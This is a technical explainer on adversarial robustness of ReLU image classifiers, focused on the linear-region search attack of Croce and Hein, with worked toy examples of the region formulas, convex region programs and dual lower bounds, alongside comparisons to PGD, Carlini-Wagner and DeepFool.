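# Adversarial attacks that search the linear regions of ReLU networks

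## Adversarial perturbations and how attacks measure robustness

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. The alteration is often too faint for a person to see. Researchers construct such inputs partly because real attackers might, and partly because the size of the smallest alteration that works is a natural measure of a network's robustness. Most methods for finding it follow the gradient of a loss function. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) instead searches the network's linear regions. A ReLU network, a common type, divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function on each. Within a region, a standard solver can find the smallest successful alteration exactly. The attack moves from region to region and keeps the smallest one found so far.

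### Classifiers, logits and ReLU units

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns K scores called logits, f_1(x), …, f_K(x), one per class. For a greyscale image, the d numbers are pixel intensities between 0 and 1. The predicted class c is the one with the highest logit. Many networks then apply a softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1 without changing their order. The margin against another class k is f_c(x) − f_k(x). The prediction stays c while every margin is positive and changes when one falls below zero. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest logits tie.

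Each unit in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the logits, takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the activation function max(0, t), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets all others to 0. For a given input, each unit is therefore either on (positive) or off (zero), and the list of these states is the activation pattern. When the pattern is fixed, each logit is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a flat-sided body called a linear region of the network.

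### The smallest perturbation that changes the decision

Write δ for the change to the input. Croce and Hein state the attacker's problem as follows:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over all δ such that max over k ≠ c of f_k(x + δ) ≥ f_c(x + δ), and x + δ lies in C.

C is the set of valid inputs. For images, it is the box in which every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. The solution is the minimal adversarial perturbation, and its norm is the distance from x to the nearest valid point on the decision boundary. The subscript p specifies which norm measures that distance. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel.

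For a classifier that is affine everywhere, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary can be calculated in one line. Suppose there are two inputs and one rival class, and the margin at x is 10 and depends on the inputs with weights 3 and 4. In ℓ2, the smallest perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary and has length 10/5 = 2, since the vector (3, 4) has length 5. In ℓ∞, it changes both inputs by the same amount, 10/(3 + 4) ≈ 1.43. In ℓ1, it changes only the input with the larger weight, by 10/4 = 2.5.

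The problem is NP-hard because a ReLU network is only piecewise affine, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves this by translating 3-SAT into a question about networks. In 3-SAT, a standard hard puzzle, each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list has at least one true term out of three. Each variable becomes a network input with value 0 or 1. For each clause, the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the number of true terms. This equals 1 if any term is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds these values over all n clauses, and the sum can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

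Networks accept fractional inputs as well as 0s and 1s, so a hardness proof has to rule out false solutions that use values between 0 and 1. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, constructs a network that counts satisfied clauses exactly on 0/1 inputs and gives no fractional input a higher score than the 0/1 input it rounds to. The hardness also doesn't depend on precisely chosen weights. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that, under a standard complexity assumption, exact verification remains intractable when small random noise is added to every weight. Computing the minimal perturbation is at least as hard as deciding whether some perturbation of size ε succeeds, because knowing the minimum is enough to decide this.

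Once the right activation pattern is known, the remaining problem is a linear program, as Wurm points out, and solvers can solve it quickly. Finding the right pattern is harder, because a naive case split over n ReLU units produces 2ⁿ subproblems. Katz and colleagues found this approach practical only for very small networks. Exact methods have improved a great deal since then, but according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge for them.

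### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from certificates

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under every perturbation of norm at most ε. Evaluators can't try every perturbation, so they find upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy instead.

An attack searches for a perturbation, up to a given size, that changes the class the network assigns to an input. If it finds one, the network is not robust at that input. If it finds none, the network may be robust there or the search may have been poor, but the evaluator counts the input as robust either way. The measured share of robust inputs is therefore an upper bound on the true share. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to the given size changes the class. Such proofs usually rely on conservative approximations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*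 (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes a simple one, interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for each unit through the network. This produces a box larger than the set of outputs the network can produce, so some robust inputs go without a proof and the certified share is a lower bound on the true share.

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack breaks 400 of those, and a certificate covers 300 others. Robust accuracy is then between 30% and 50%, with 200 images undecided. A better attack that breaks another 150 would lower the upper bound to 35% without any change to the network.

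An attack can fail because it is weak, even when the network is not robust. This happened with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then found adversarial examples for 100% of the images on distilled networks.

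### PGD, CW and DeepFool

Three gradient-based attacks serve as the usual points of comparison.

**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** searches for an adversarial example within distance ε of x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point in the ball of radius ε around x, step in the direction that raises the loss, and project the point back onto the ball if it has left. In the ℓ∞ version, each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount α, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which grows as the softmax probability of the correct class shrinks. The user chooses α, the number of steps, the number of random restarts and the loss. PGD can stall at a local maximum of the loss before the class changes. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual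 test images, found that the final losses were tightly bunched, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist. The conjecture was optimistic, as *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports that PGD can overestimate robustness by a wide margin, and gives the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two reasons.

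**The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW)** looks for a small perturbation directly. In its ℓ2 form it picks a target class t and runs gradient descent on

‖δ‖₂² + λ · max(0, max over k ≠ t of f_k(x + δ) − f_t(x + δ)).

The penalty vanishes once the target class has the highest logit, and from then on only the size of δ matters. λ needs the most tuning. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that values below 0.1 rarely produced an adversarial example, while values above 1 always did but with larger perturbations than necessary. They find the smallest workable λ by binary search, which in their comparison of objectives took 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps, or 200,000 steps per image and target. They use logits instead of cross-entropy because the average gradient of cross-entropy was about 2⁻²⁰ around the clean image and about ½ at the closest adversarial example, so no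 single λ worked for the whole descent. The descent can still settle in a local minimum, and the remedy is again to restart from random points nearby.

**DeepFool** (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is a fast attack that treats the network as if it were affine everywhere, with the slope it has at the current point. For each rival class, it divides the margin by the norm of the margin's gradient, as in the worked example above, to estimate the distance to that part of the decision boundary. It steps to the nearest part, recomputes the slopes, and repeats until the class changes. It also lengthens the perturbation by 2% to push the point across the boundary. It has few settings to tune; *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the number of classes to test, a stopping criterion and a cap on iterations. On a small convolutional MNIST network,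 DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, while an older optimisation method took more than four seconds. However, the procedure is greedy, and its inventors say it may not find the smallest perturbation. In a ReLU network, the affine approximation is exact inside the current linear region but usually wrong outside it, and DeepFool steps without checking where the region ends. Each step also starts from the last point reached, so the sum of the steps may not be the shortest way from x to the boundary.

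### Adversarial training, gradient masking and smoothness defences

Adversarial training means training on perturbed inputs that an attack generates during training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem, choosing the weights that minimise the highest loss any allowed perturbation can cause on each input, averaged over the data. Since nobody can compute that highest loss exactly, they substitute the loss that PGD finds. Melis and colleagues point out that this makes the training objective a lower bound on the true worst case. A network can therefore have a low training loss and still be fooled by a stronger attack.

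Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes defences whose design makes masking inevitable from those that acquire it through training. Distillation is one example of masking, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) trace its apparent success to inflated softmax inputs in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. After they scaled those inputs back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack, it succeeded on 96.4% of images. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that masking is a matter of degree rather than a property that a network either has or lacks.

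A smoothness defence makes the network or its loss flatter, less curved or less sensitive to its input. Some versions add a penalty during training. Others, such as Lipschitz networks, use an architecture that limits how fast the logits can change. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists Lipschitz networks among the main ways of obtaining a certificate. If a margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, a margin of m protects the input out to a distance of m/L. A penalty that flattens the loss around the training images gives no such guarantee, and may only remove the slope that a gradient attack needs.

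### Where region search came from

In 2018, researchers could measure robustness with exact solvers, which did not scale to large networks, or with gradient attacks, which could miss adversarial examples. Croce and Hein proposed rLR-QP as a middle option. The attack samples points at random, identifies the linear region containing each one, and solves a convex optimisation problem in that region. In ℓ2 this problem is a quadratic program, hence the "QP". They claimed that the attack is "less susceptible to defences targeting their functional properties", such as gradient-based defences, because it relies on the geometry of the regions. They tested it on networks with ordinary and adversarial training, but for defences that mask gradients on purpose, they supported the claim only by reasoning from how the attack works.

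The original attack handled only fully connected networks, with up to about 10,000 hidden units. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) extended it in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. Their version, the Linear Region attack, runs on graphics processors, also handles convolutional and residual networks, and scales to more than 2.5 million units. Both papers' titles call the attack "gradient-free" because its search does not descend a loss over inputs, so the user has no step size to select with care. The attacker still needs full access to the weights, and the 2019 solver uses an accelerated gradient method on the convex problem inside each region.

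## Computing the linear region around an input

A region search needs the affine function that the network computes on each linear region it visits, and the inequalities that separate that region from its neighbours. Both follow from the activation pattern, which an ordinary forward pass (the layer-by-layer calculation of the network's output) produces.

### A toy network with four regions

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, which can be any real numbers, and two hidden units:

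h1 = ReLU(x1) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − 1).

The first of the two classes has logit 2 − h1 − 2·h2 and the second always has logit 0, so the margin of the first over the second is m = 2 − h1 − 2·h2.

At the test input (0.5, 0.5), the first unit receives 0.5 and is on. The second receives −0.5 and is off. The margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the network predicts the first class. Every other input with x1 above 0 and x2 below 1 produces the same pattern. For all of them h1 equals x1 and h2 equals 0, so the margin is 2 − x1. The other three patterns work the same way:

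| h1 | h2 | Region | Margin m |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 1 | 2 − x1 |
| on | on | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 1 | 4 − x1 − 2·x2 |
| off | on | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ 1 | 4 − 2·x2 |
| off | off | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 1 | 2 |

Neighbouring formulas give the same value where their regions meet. For instance, 4 − x1 − 2·x2 becomes 2 − x1 on the line x2 = 1. The margin is therefore continuous, although its slope jumps at each border.

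### The formulas for V, a and Q(x)

Croce and Hein give formulas for computing the linear region around an input in a fully connected network of any depth. The network has d inputs and L hidden layers, with n_l units in layer l. W⁽ˡ⁾ is the matrix of weights entering layer l, and b⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector of biases the layer adds. Layer L + 1 produces the logits. The pre-activations of layer l, written f⁽ˡ⁾(x), are the values its units hold before the ReLU.

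The forward pass at x computes all the pre-activations, and their signs show which units are on. Two diagonal matrices record the signs for each layer:

- Σ⁽ˡ⁾ has a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off.
- Δ⁽ˡ⁾ has +1 for each unit that is on and −1 for each unit that is off.

Multiplying by Σ⁽ˡ⁾ does exactly what the ReLU does at x, and at every other input with the same pattern. With each ReLU replaced by its matrix, the network is a chain of matrix multiplications and additions, and multiplying out the chain gives

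f⁽ᵏ⁾(z) = V⁽ᵏ⁾z + a⁽ᵏ⁾, where

V⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ Σ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ ⋯ Σ⁽¹⁾ W⁽¹⁾

a⁽ᵏ⁾ = b⁽ᵏ⁾ + W⁽ᵏ⁾ Σ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ b⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + … + W⁽ᵏ⁾ Σ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ ⋯ W⁽²⁾ Σ⁽¹⁾ b⁽¹⁾.

Here z is any input in the same region as x. Row i of V⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the d weights that connect the inputs to the pre-activation of unit i in layer k. The vector a⁽ᵏ⁾ collects the biases of all layers up to k, each carried forward through the layers above it. A program builds both one layer at a time, starting from V⁽¹⁾ = W⁽¹⁾ and a⁽¹⁾ = b⁽¹⁾. At each new layer k, it multiplies the previous matrix and vector by W⁽ᵏ⁾Σ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, then adds b⁽ᵏ⁾ to the resulting vector. The logits are f(z) = Vz + a, where V and a are the matrix and vector for the output layer.

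The region containing x is

Q(x) = { z : Δ⁽ˡ⁾(V⁽ˡ⁾z + a⁽ˡ⁾) ≥ 0 for l = 1, …, L }.

This is one linear inequality per hidden unit, or N = n₁ + … + n_L inequalities. If a unit is on at x, its pre-activation must stay at or above zero. If it is off, the −1 in Δ⁽ˡ⁾ flips the sign, so its pre-activation must stay at or below zero. Each inequality keeps one side of a flat boundary, so the region is convex. It may be unbounded, as all four regions of the toy network are, but for images the limits on pixel values bound it. An input exactly on a border satisfies the inequalities of more than one region. Such inputs have zero volume, and Croce and Hein ignore them.

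In the toy network, W⁽¹⁾ is the identity matrix and b⁽¹⁾ = (0, −1). At the test input, Σ⁽¹⁾ has the diagonal (1, 0). The first logit has output weights (−1, −2), and multiplying them by Σ⁽¹⁾ gives (−1, 0). Its constant is 2 + (−1)·0 + 0·(−1) = 2. The logit is therefore 2 − z1, as in the table. Δ⁽¹⁾ has the diagonal (1, −1), so the inequalities are z1 ≥ 0 and −(z2 − 1) ≥ 0.

### Boundaries that bend in deeper layers

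In a second hidden layer, a unit's boundary depends on which first-layer units are active. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with inputs x and y and two hidden layers of three units each. The first layer's units receive x, y and −y, respectively, and output h1, h2 and h3. The first unit of the second layer receives −h1 + h2 − h3.

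At the input (1, 2), h1 = x, h2 = y and h3 = 0. That second-layer unit therefore receives y − x. It is on, so it adds the inequality y > x. The six units give six inequalities, but only x > 0 and y > x form sides of the region. The others repeat these or follow from them.

Where x is negative, h1 is 0, and the same second-layer unit switches at y = 0 instead. Its boundary runs along the negative x-axis to the origin and then turns up the diagonal y = x. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) calls these boundaries "bent hyperplanes". For all but exceptional choices of weights, a boundary bends only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. V, a and the inequalities hold only in the region where an attack computed them, so it has to recompute them in every new region.

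Croce and Hein describe the extra computation over a normal forward pass as slight. That is fair for the activation pattern but optimistic for the full matrices, because V⁽ˡ⁾ has d columns and each one has to pass through every layer. Croce and colleagues later estimated that computing the boundaries takes about as much computation as d forward passes, with memory proportional to N times d. Their largest network has 2.88 million units and classifies CIFAR-10 images, which are colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. With d = 3,072, the inequalities would need nearly 9 billion coefficients, or about 35 gigabytes at four bytes each.

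The 2019 attack computes products with the matrices V⁽ˡ⁾ without storing the matrices themselves. V⁽ˡ⁾ is the Jacobian of layer l, the matrix of derivatives of its pre-activations with respect to the inputs, so standard automatic differentiation software can multiply it by a vector without forming the full matrix. The product V⁽ˡ⁾u takes one forward pass, and wᵀV⁽ˡ⁾ takes a forward and a backward pass. The constants then follow from a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(x) − V⁽ˡ⁾x.

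### Convolution, pooling and other layers

To go beyond fully connected networks, Croce and colleagues write every layer as an affine function of the input and all earlier layers' outputs, then determine where that function stays valid.

Several common layers are affine everywhere, so they change V and a but add no inequalities. A convolution is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat across the image. Average pooling replaces each group of p values with its mean, so the nonzero entries of its matrix are 1/p. A skip connection feeds an earlier layer's output into a later layer, usually by addition, and the sum of two affine functions is affine. Batch normalisation is affine at inference because it subtracts a stored mean and divides by a stored standard deviation, which are the same for every input. During training it isn't affine, because the mean and standard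 deviation come from the current batch of images.

A ReLU layer adds one inequality per unit, and so does a leaky ReLU layer, which multiplies negative values by a small fixed slope instead of setting them to zero. This slope replaces the 0 in Σ⁽ˡ⁾, and the inequalities keep the same form because the function's slope still changes at zero.

Max-pooling returns the largest value in each group. If a group holds 3, 7, 1 and 2, the layer returns the second value, and the group's row in the layer's matrix has a 1 in second place and zeros elsewhere. That row remains correct as long as the second value is the largest, so the group adds three inequalities, each comparing the second value with one of the others. In a network with max-pooling, a complete activation pattern must therefore list the position of the largest value in each group as well as the units that are on.

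Some operations, such as dividing each image by its own standard deviation, aren't piecewise affine, so no choice of inequalities makes the method exact for them.

### How neighbouring regions meet

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, prove that the linear regions form a polyhedral complex, which means that when two regions touch, they meet in a whole side, edge or corner of both. The result also holds for networks with convolutions, skip connections, and max or average pooling.

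In a ReLU network without exact coincidences among its weights, two regions that share a full side differ in the on/off state of only one unit. In the toy network, crossing x1 = 0 switches only h1, and crossing x2 = 1 switches only h2. The test input's region differs in both units from the region with h1 off and h2 on, and the two touch only at the corner (0, 1). A region has at most one side per ReLU, so it can have thousands of sides in a network of moderate size.

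### How many regions a network has

Stargalla and colleagues find six definitions of "linear region" in use. The loosest counts every activation pattern that some input produces, even if those inputs form only a line or a point. The strictest counts distinct affine functions, so separate pieces of the input space are one region if the same function applies on them. Their six-unit example has seven regions by the loosest definition and three by the strictest. All six definitions give four regions for the toy network.

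The difference between activation regions and linear regions matters little for an attack. Hanin and Rolnick show that for typical weights, most activation patterns have their own slope. The main exception is an input that turns off every unit in a layer, because the output then no longer depends on the earlier layers. There, a search over activation patterns may solve several problems where one would be enough, but it doesn't miss any adversarial examples.

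A network with N ReLU units has at most 2ᴺ linear regions, one for each combination of on and off units. If the network has one hidden layer, each of its m units contributes one flat boundary. When these boundaries are in general position, they divide d-dimensional input space into exactly C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. For the toy network this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The sum equals 2ᵐ when m is at most d, and it is about mᵈ/d! when m is much larger than d.

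*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that, for a fixed number of inputs, the maximum number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width. However, Patel and Montúfar (2024) note in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* that the weights that reach this maximum typically fill only a small part of the space of possible weights.

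Hanin and Rolnick bound the average number of linear regions over random weights. If a network has more hidden units (N) than inputs (d), the expected number of regions per unit of volume is at most (TN)ᵈ/d!, where T depends on how steep the pre-activations are and how tightly the biases cluster. The bound doesn't depend on depth, because a large number of regions requires individual units to switch on and off many times across the input space, and random weights rarely make a unit's pre-activation cross its threshold that often. Gradient training doesn't seem to learn these repeated crossings easily either.

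They checked this on fully connected MNIST networks by counting the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, as the theory predicts for two dimensions. Over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), it dipped slightly and then recovered. They also trained a 96-unit network to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task that should reward extra regions. The predicted starting count was 96²/2 = 4,608, and training never raised the count by more than a small factor.

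The typical count is "surprisingly few" only relative to the maximum, and for images it is still far too large to enumerate. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so for a network with 10,000 hidden units, Nᵈ/d! is roughly 10¹²⁰⁵, compared with about 10³⁰¹⁰ for 2ᴺ. The better bound doesn't help for small networks. One of Croce and Hein's test networks had a single hidden layer of 50 units, fewer than the number of pixels, so with weights in general position all 2⁵⁰ patterns (about 10¹⁵) occur somewhere in the input space.

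Exact counts of linear regions exist only for small cases. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) represents the states of the units as integer variables in an optimisation problem and uses a solver to list every valid combination. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, also describes an approximation that requires less computation, which moves along a line and looks for the nearest boundary in each layer.

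Better software won't remove the limit on exact counting. Stargalla and colleagues show that counting a ReLU network's linear regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard. A region search relies on finding the region around a given input, which has none of this difficulty.

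### How large the regions are

One measure of a region's size is the distance from the input to the region's nearest border. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in a freshly initialised network with N neurons, this distance is on average at least a constant divided by N, and finds that it changes little during training. According to *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023), the distance is also at most a constant divided by N, and the constants stay near 1 throughout training.

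If the same rule held for the CIFAR-10 network with 2.88 million units, the nearest border would be about 0.00000035 away. Croce and colleagues tested that network with ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.05 and more, over 100,000 times that distance. This is an extrapolation, because Hanin and Rolnick expect their related results to carry over to convolutional networks but haven't checked the proofs. Still, it suggests that an adversarial perturbation of ordinary size usually moves the input into a different linear region.

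Patel and Montúfar measure the density of region borders around real data. They take a small ball around an input, divide the area of the borders inside it by the ball's volume, and let the ball shrink. Because small changes in the weights can move borders, they add random noise to the biases, take the expected value, and average it over the data. A unit adds to this density when its pre-activation is close to its threshold, and adds more when the pre-activation changes steeply with the input. It counts only if a chain of active units connects it to the output.

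Humayun and colleagues (2024) found that the number of regions near the training data falls sharply late in training, while robustness to adversarial examples rises. A later paper replicated similar experiments. Hanin and Rolnick had earlier found roughly constant counts, but the two results are compatible. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions across whole lines and planes, and their MNIST plane counts stopped after 20 epochs, whereas the late drop occurs near the data and only in the final phase of training. The link to robustness is a correlation, and it has encouraged attempts to train for larger regions directly.

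The distance to the nearest border is also a poor guide to how far a region extends in other directions. The toy network's test input is only 0.5 from two borders, yet its region extends infinitely to the right and downwards. Croce and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on German traffic signs. They drew a line from a test image to a training image of another class, found a point on it where the decision changed, and searched that point's region for the boundary point closest to the test image. In the examples they show, the images at the start and end of this search look quite different and are a considerable ℓ2 distance apart, although they belong to the same region. These are a few selected pairs, and the solver satisfies the region's inequalities only approximately, so the second image may lie slightly outside the region. They are still good evidence that some regions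 are wide enough to contain visibly different images.

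## Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation inside one region

The attack by Croce and Hein solves a convex optimisation problem, the region program, in each linear region it visits.

### The region program

Let x be the test input, c its predicted class and k a rival class. The attack picks a point y and computes V, a and the region Q(y) there. It then minimises ‖δ‖ₚ over all perturbations δ that meet three conditions:

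- (V_k − V_c)·(x + δ) + a_k − a_c ≥ 0, so the rival's logit is at least as high as the current one. V_k and V_c are the rows of V for the two classes. The inputs that satisfy this inequality form a half-space.
- x + δ lies in Q(y).
- Every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

The perturbation always starts from x, even when y and its region are some distance away.

These conditions are all linear in δ, so the allowed points form a polytope, and the type of optimisation problem depends only on the norm. For ℓ2, minimising the squared length gives the same answer as minimising the length and makes the problem a quadratic program. For ℓ∞, the solver adds one variable t, requires every entry of δ to lie between −t and t, and minimises t. For ℓ1, it adds a variable t_i for each pixel, requires δ_i to lie between −t_i and t_i, and minimises the sum of the t_i. Both of these are linear programs.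 All three problems are convex, so every local minimum is also a global one, and a solver can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum as gradient descent on a network's loss can.

The attack solves a separate program for each rival class because the full problem requires only that at least one rival outscore class c. The inputs that meet this condition form a union of half-spaces, which usually isn't convex. On MNIST, for example, one point might be classified as 3 and another as 8, while the point halfway between them is still classified as c. Once the rival class k is fixed, the problem is convex, and the smallest of the K − 1 solutions is the exact answer for the region. This takes 9 programs per region for MNIST or CIFAR-10 and 42 for the German traffic signs. To save time on their networks with five and ten hidden layers, Croce and Hein solved only the program for the class of the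 adversarial example they started from.

The network may assign the solution for class k to a third class with an even higher logit, but its decision has still changed. An attacker who wants a particular class s needs a stricter program, in which the logit of s is at least as high as every other logit. Croce and colleagues note that this is still a single convex problem, with K − 1 decision inequalities instead of one.

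A region program can also be infeasible, meaning that no point satisfies all its conditions. In that case the logit of k stays below the logit of c throughout the part of the region that lies in the pixel range. If the programs for all rivals are infeasible, the network predicts c everywhere in that part, which proves robustness there but not in the enormous number of other regions. Croce and Hein report that at least one class typically yields an adversarial input.

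In the opposite case, the rival class scores higher than c everywhere in the region. The decision inequality then doesn't affect the solution, which is the point of the region nearest to x. This point lies on the region's border, and the decision boundary is closer to x, in another region.

### The same program from a mixed-integer solver

Seck, Loosli and Canu (2021), in *Linear Program Powered Attack*, reach the same program from exact verification. An exact solver can describe a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Each hidden unit has a pre-activation u, an output h and a state s that must be 0 or 1. Four inequalities tie them together:

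h ≥ 0, h ≥ u, h ≤ M·s, and h ≤ u + M·(1 − s),

where M is a constant at least as large as any pre-activation can be in absolute value. If s is 1, the inequalities force h to equal u, which is possible only if u is at least 0. If s is 0, they force h to equal 0, which is possible only if u is at most 0.

Seck and colleagues run an input through the network and fix every s to match its activation pattern. This leaves no states to branch over, so the mixed-integer program becomes a linear program for ℓ∞ or a quadratic program for ℓ2. They keep the outputs of the hidden units as variables, so they don't have to compute V and a, but the program then has more variables than the image has pixels.

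### Solving the toy network's four programs

The toy network from earlier has the margin 2 − h1 − 2·h2, and the test input is (0.5, 0.5). The network has two classes, so each of its four regions needs one program. Its inputs can be any real numbers, so there is no pixel range to enforce.

| h1 | h2 | The decision flips where | Nearest point in ℓ2 | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
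| on | off | x1 ≥ 2 | (2, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| on | on | x1 + 2·x2 ≥ 4 | (1, 1.5) | √1.25 ≈ 1.118 | 1.25 | 0.833 |
| off | on | x2 ≥ 2 | (0, 2) | √2.5 ≈ 1.581 | 2 | 1.5 |
| off | off | nowhere | none | none | none | none |

In the test input's own region, where h1 is on and h2 is off, the smallest change that flips the decision is to raise x1 from 0.5 to 2.

With both units on, the margin is 4 − x1 − 2·x2. Extending this formula to the test input gives 2.5, and its weights (1, 2) have length √5, so the distance to the line where the formula equals zero is 2.5/√5 ≈ 1.118. The perturbation is (0.5, 1), which moves the input to (1, 1.5). That point satisfies x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 1, so the region's inequalities don't change the answer.

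The region's constraints change the solution when h1 is off and h2 is on. The nearest point with x2 ≥ 2 is (0.5, 2), but the region only contains points with x1 ≤ 0, so the solution becomes (0, 2) and the distance grows from 1.5 to 1.581. With both units off, the margin is 2 at every point in the region, so the program is infeasible.

The minimal adversarial perturbation in ℓ2 therefore has length 1.118, and it leads into a neighbouring region. DeepFool would miss it. At the test input, the margin is 1.5 and falls only as x1 rises, so DeepFool steps to (2, 0.5), and its usual 2% extension takes the perturbation to 1.53. The class has changed, so it stops there, with a perturbation 37% longer than necessary. A region search that solves only the program for the input's own region does about as badly. To improve on DeepFool, the search must also solve the programs for other regions and measure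 each solution's distance from the original input.

The pixel range can restrict the perturbation as much as the region's borders do. If the two toy inputs were pixels between 0 and 1, the margin could not fall below 1, so all four programs would be infeasible.

### A lower bound that shows when to stop

Most regions that an attack visits contain no adversarial perturbation smaller than the best one already found. Solving the optimization problems for these regions exactly would waste time, because it is enough to show that each region's smallest perturbation is no smaller than the current best. Croce and colleagues do this with the dual problem, whose values are lower bounds on the size of that perturbation.

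Write z = x + δ for the candidate input, and collect the decision inequality and the region's inequalities into Az ≤ b, with one row of A per inequality. The ℓ2 region program becomes

minimise ½‖z − x‖² over all z such that Az ≤ b and 0 ≤ z ≤ 1.

The factor ½ doesn't change which z is best, but it has to be used consistently in the problem and its dual. Croce and colleagues omit it when they state the problem, although their dual assumes it. Their released code, *linear region attack*, includes it in both.

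The dual attaches a multiplier, a number that is at least 0, to every inequality. Let μ hold the multipliers for Az ≤ b, α those for z ≤ 1, and β those for z ≥ 0. The Lagrangian adds each inequality's violation, weighted by its multiplier, to the objective:

½‖z − x‖² + μᵀ(Az − b) + αᵀ(z − 1) − βᵀz.

If z satisfies all the inequalities, none of the added terms is positive, so the Lagrangian is at most ½‖z − x‖². Its minimum over all z, including those that violate the inequalities, is therefore a lower bound on the region program's optimal value for any nonnegative multipliers. This is called weak duality.

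The minimum is easy to compute because the Lagrangian is quadratic in z. Setting its derivative to zero gives z = x − g, where g = Aᵀμ + α − β. Substituting this back gives the dual value

q = −½‖g‖² + gᵀx − μᵀb − αᵀ1,

where 1 stands for a vector of ones. The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that make q as large as possible. If the region program has a solution, the largest q equals the smallest ½‖z − x‖². If the best perturbation found so far has length r, the solver can abandon a region as soon as q reaches ½r². The text of the 2019 paper compares q with r itself, but the released code uses ½r², which is the correct threshold.

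Suppose the attack on the toy network has already found the point (1, 1.5), so that ½r² = 0.625. It now visits the region with h1 off and h2 on. The decision inequality there is x2 ≥ 2, or −z2 ≤ −2 in the form the solver uses. With multiplier μ on this inequality and 0 on the others, g = (0, −μ) and

q = −½μ² − 0.5μ + 2μ = 1.5μ − ½μ².

At μ = 1.5 this equals 1.125, which is more than 0.625. No adversarial example in the region can be closer than √(2 × 1.125) = 1.5, and the attack has already found one at distance 1.118, so it can drop the region. Any μ between 0.5 and 2.5 is enough to rule the region out. The exact minimum for the region is ½ × 2.5 = 1.25. Reaching it would also take a multiplier of 0.5 on the inequality z1 ≤ 0, which is not needed to drop the region.

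The solver can discard infeasible regions with the same test. With both toy units off, the decision inequality becomes 0 ≤ −2, which is false for every input. A multiplier μ on this inequality gives q = 2μ, which exceeds 0.625 once μ exceeds 0.3125. In general, the dual value of an infeasible region program can grow without limit, so the solver doesn't need a separate check for infeasibility, although it may run out of iterations before q reaches the threshold.

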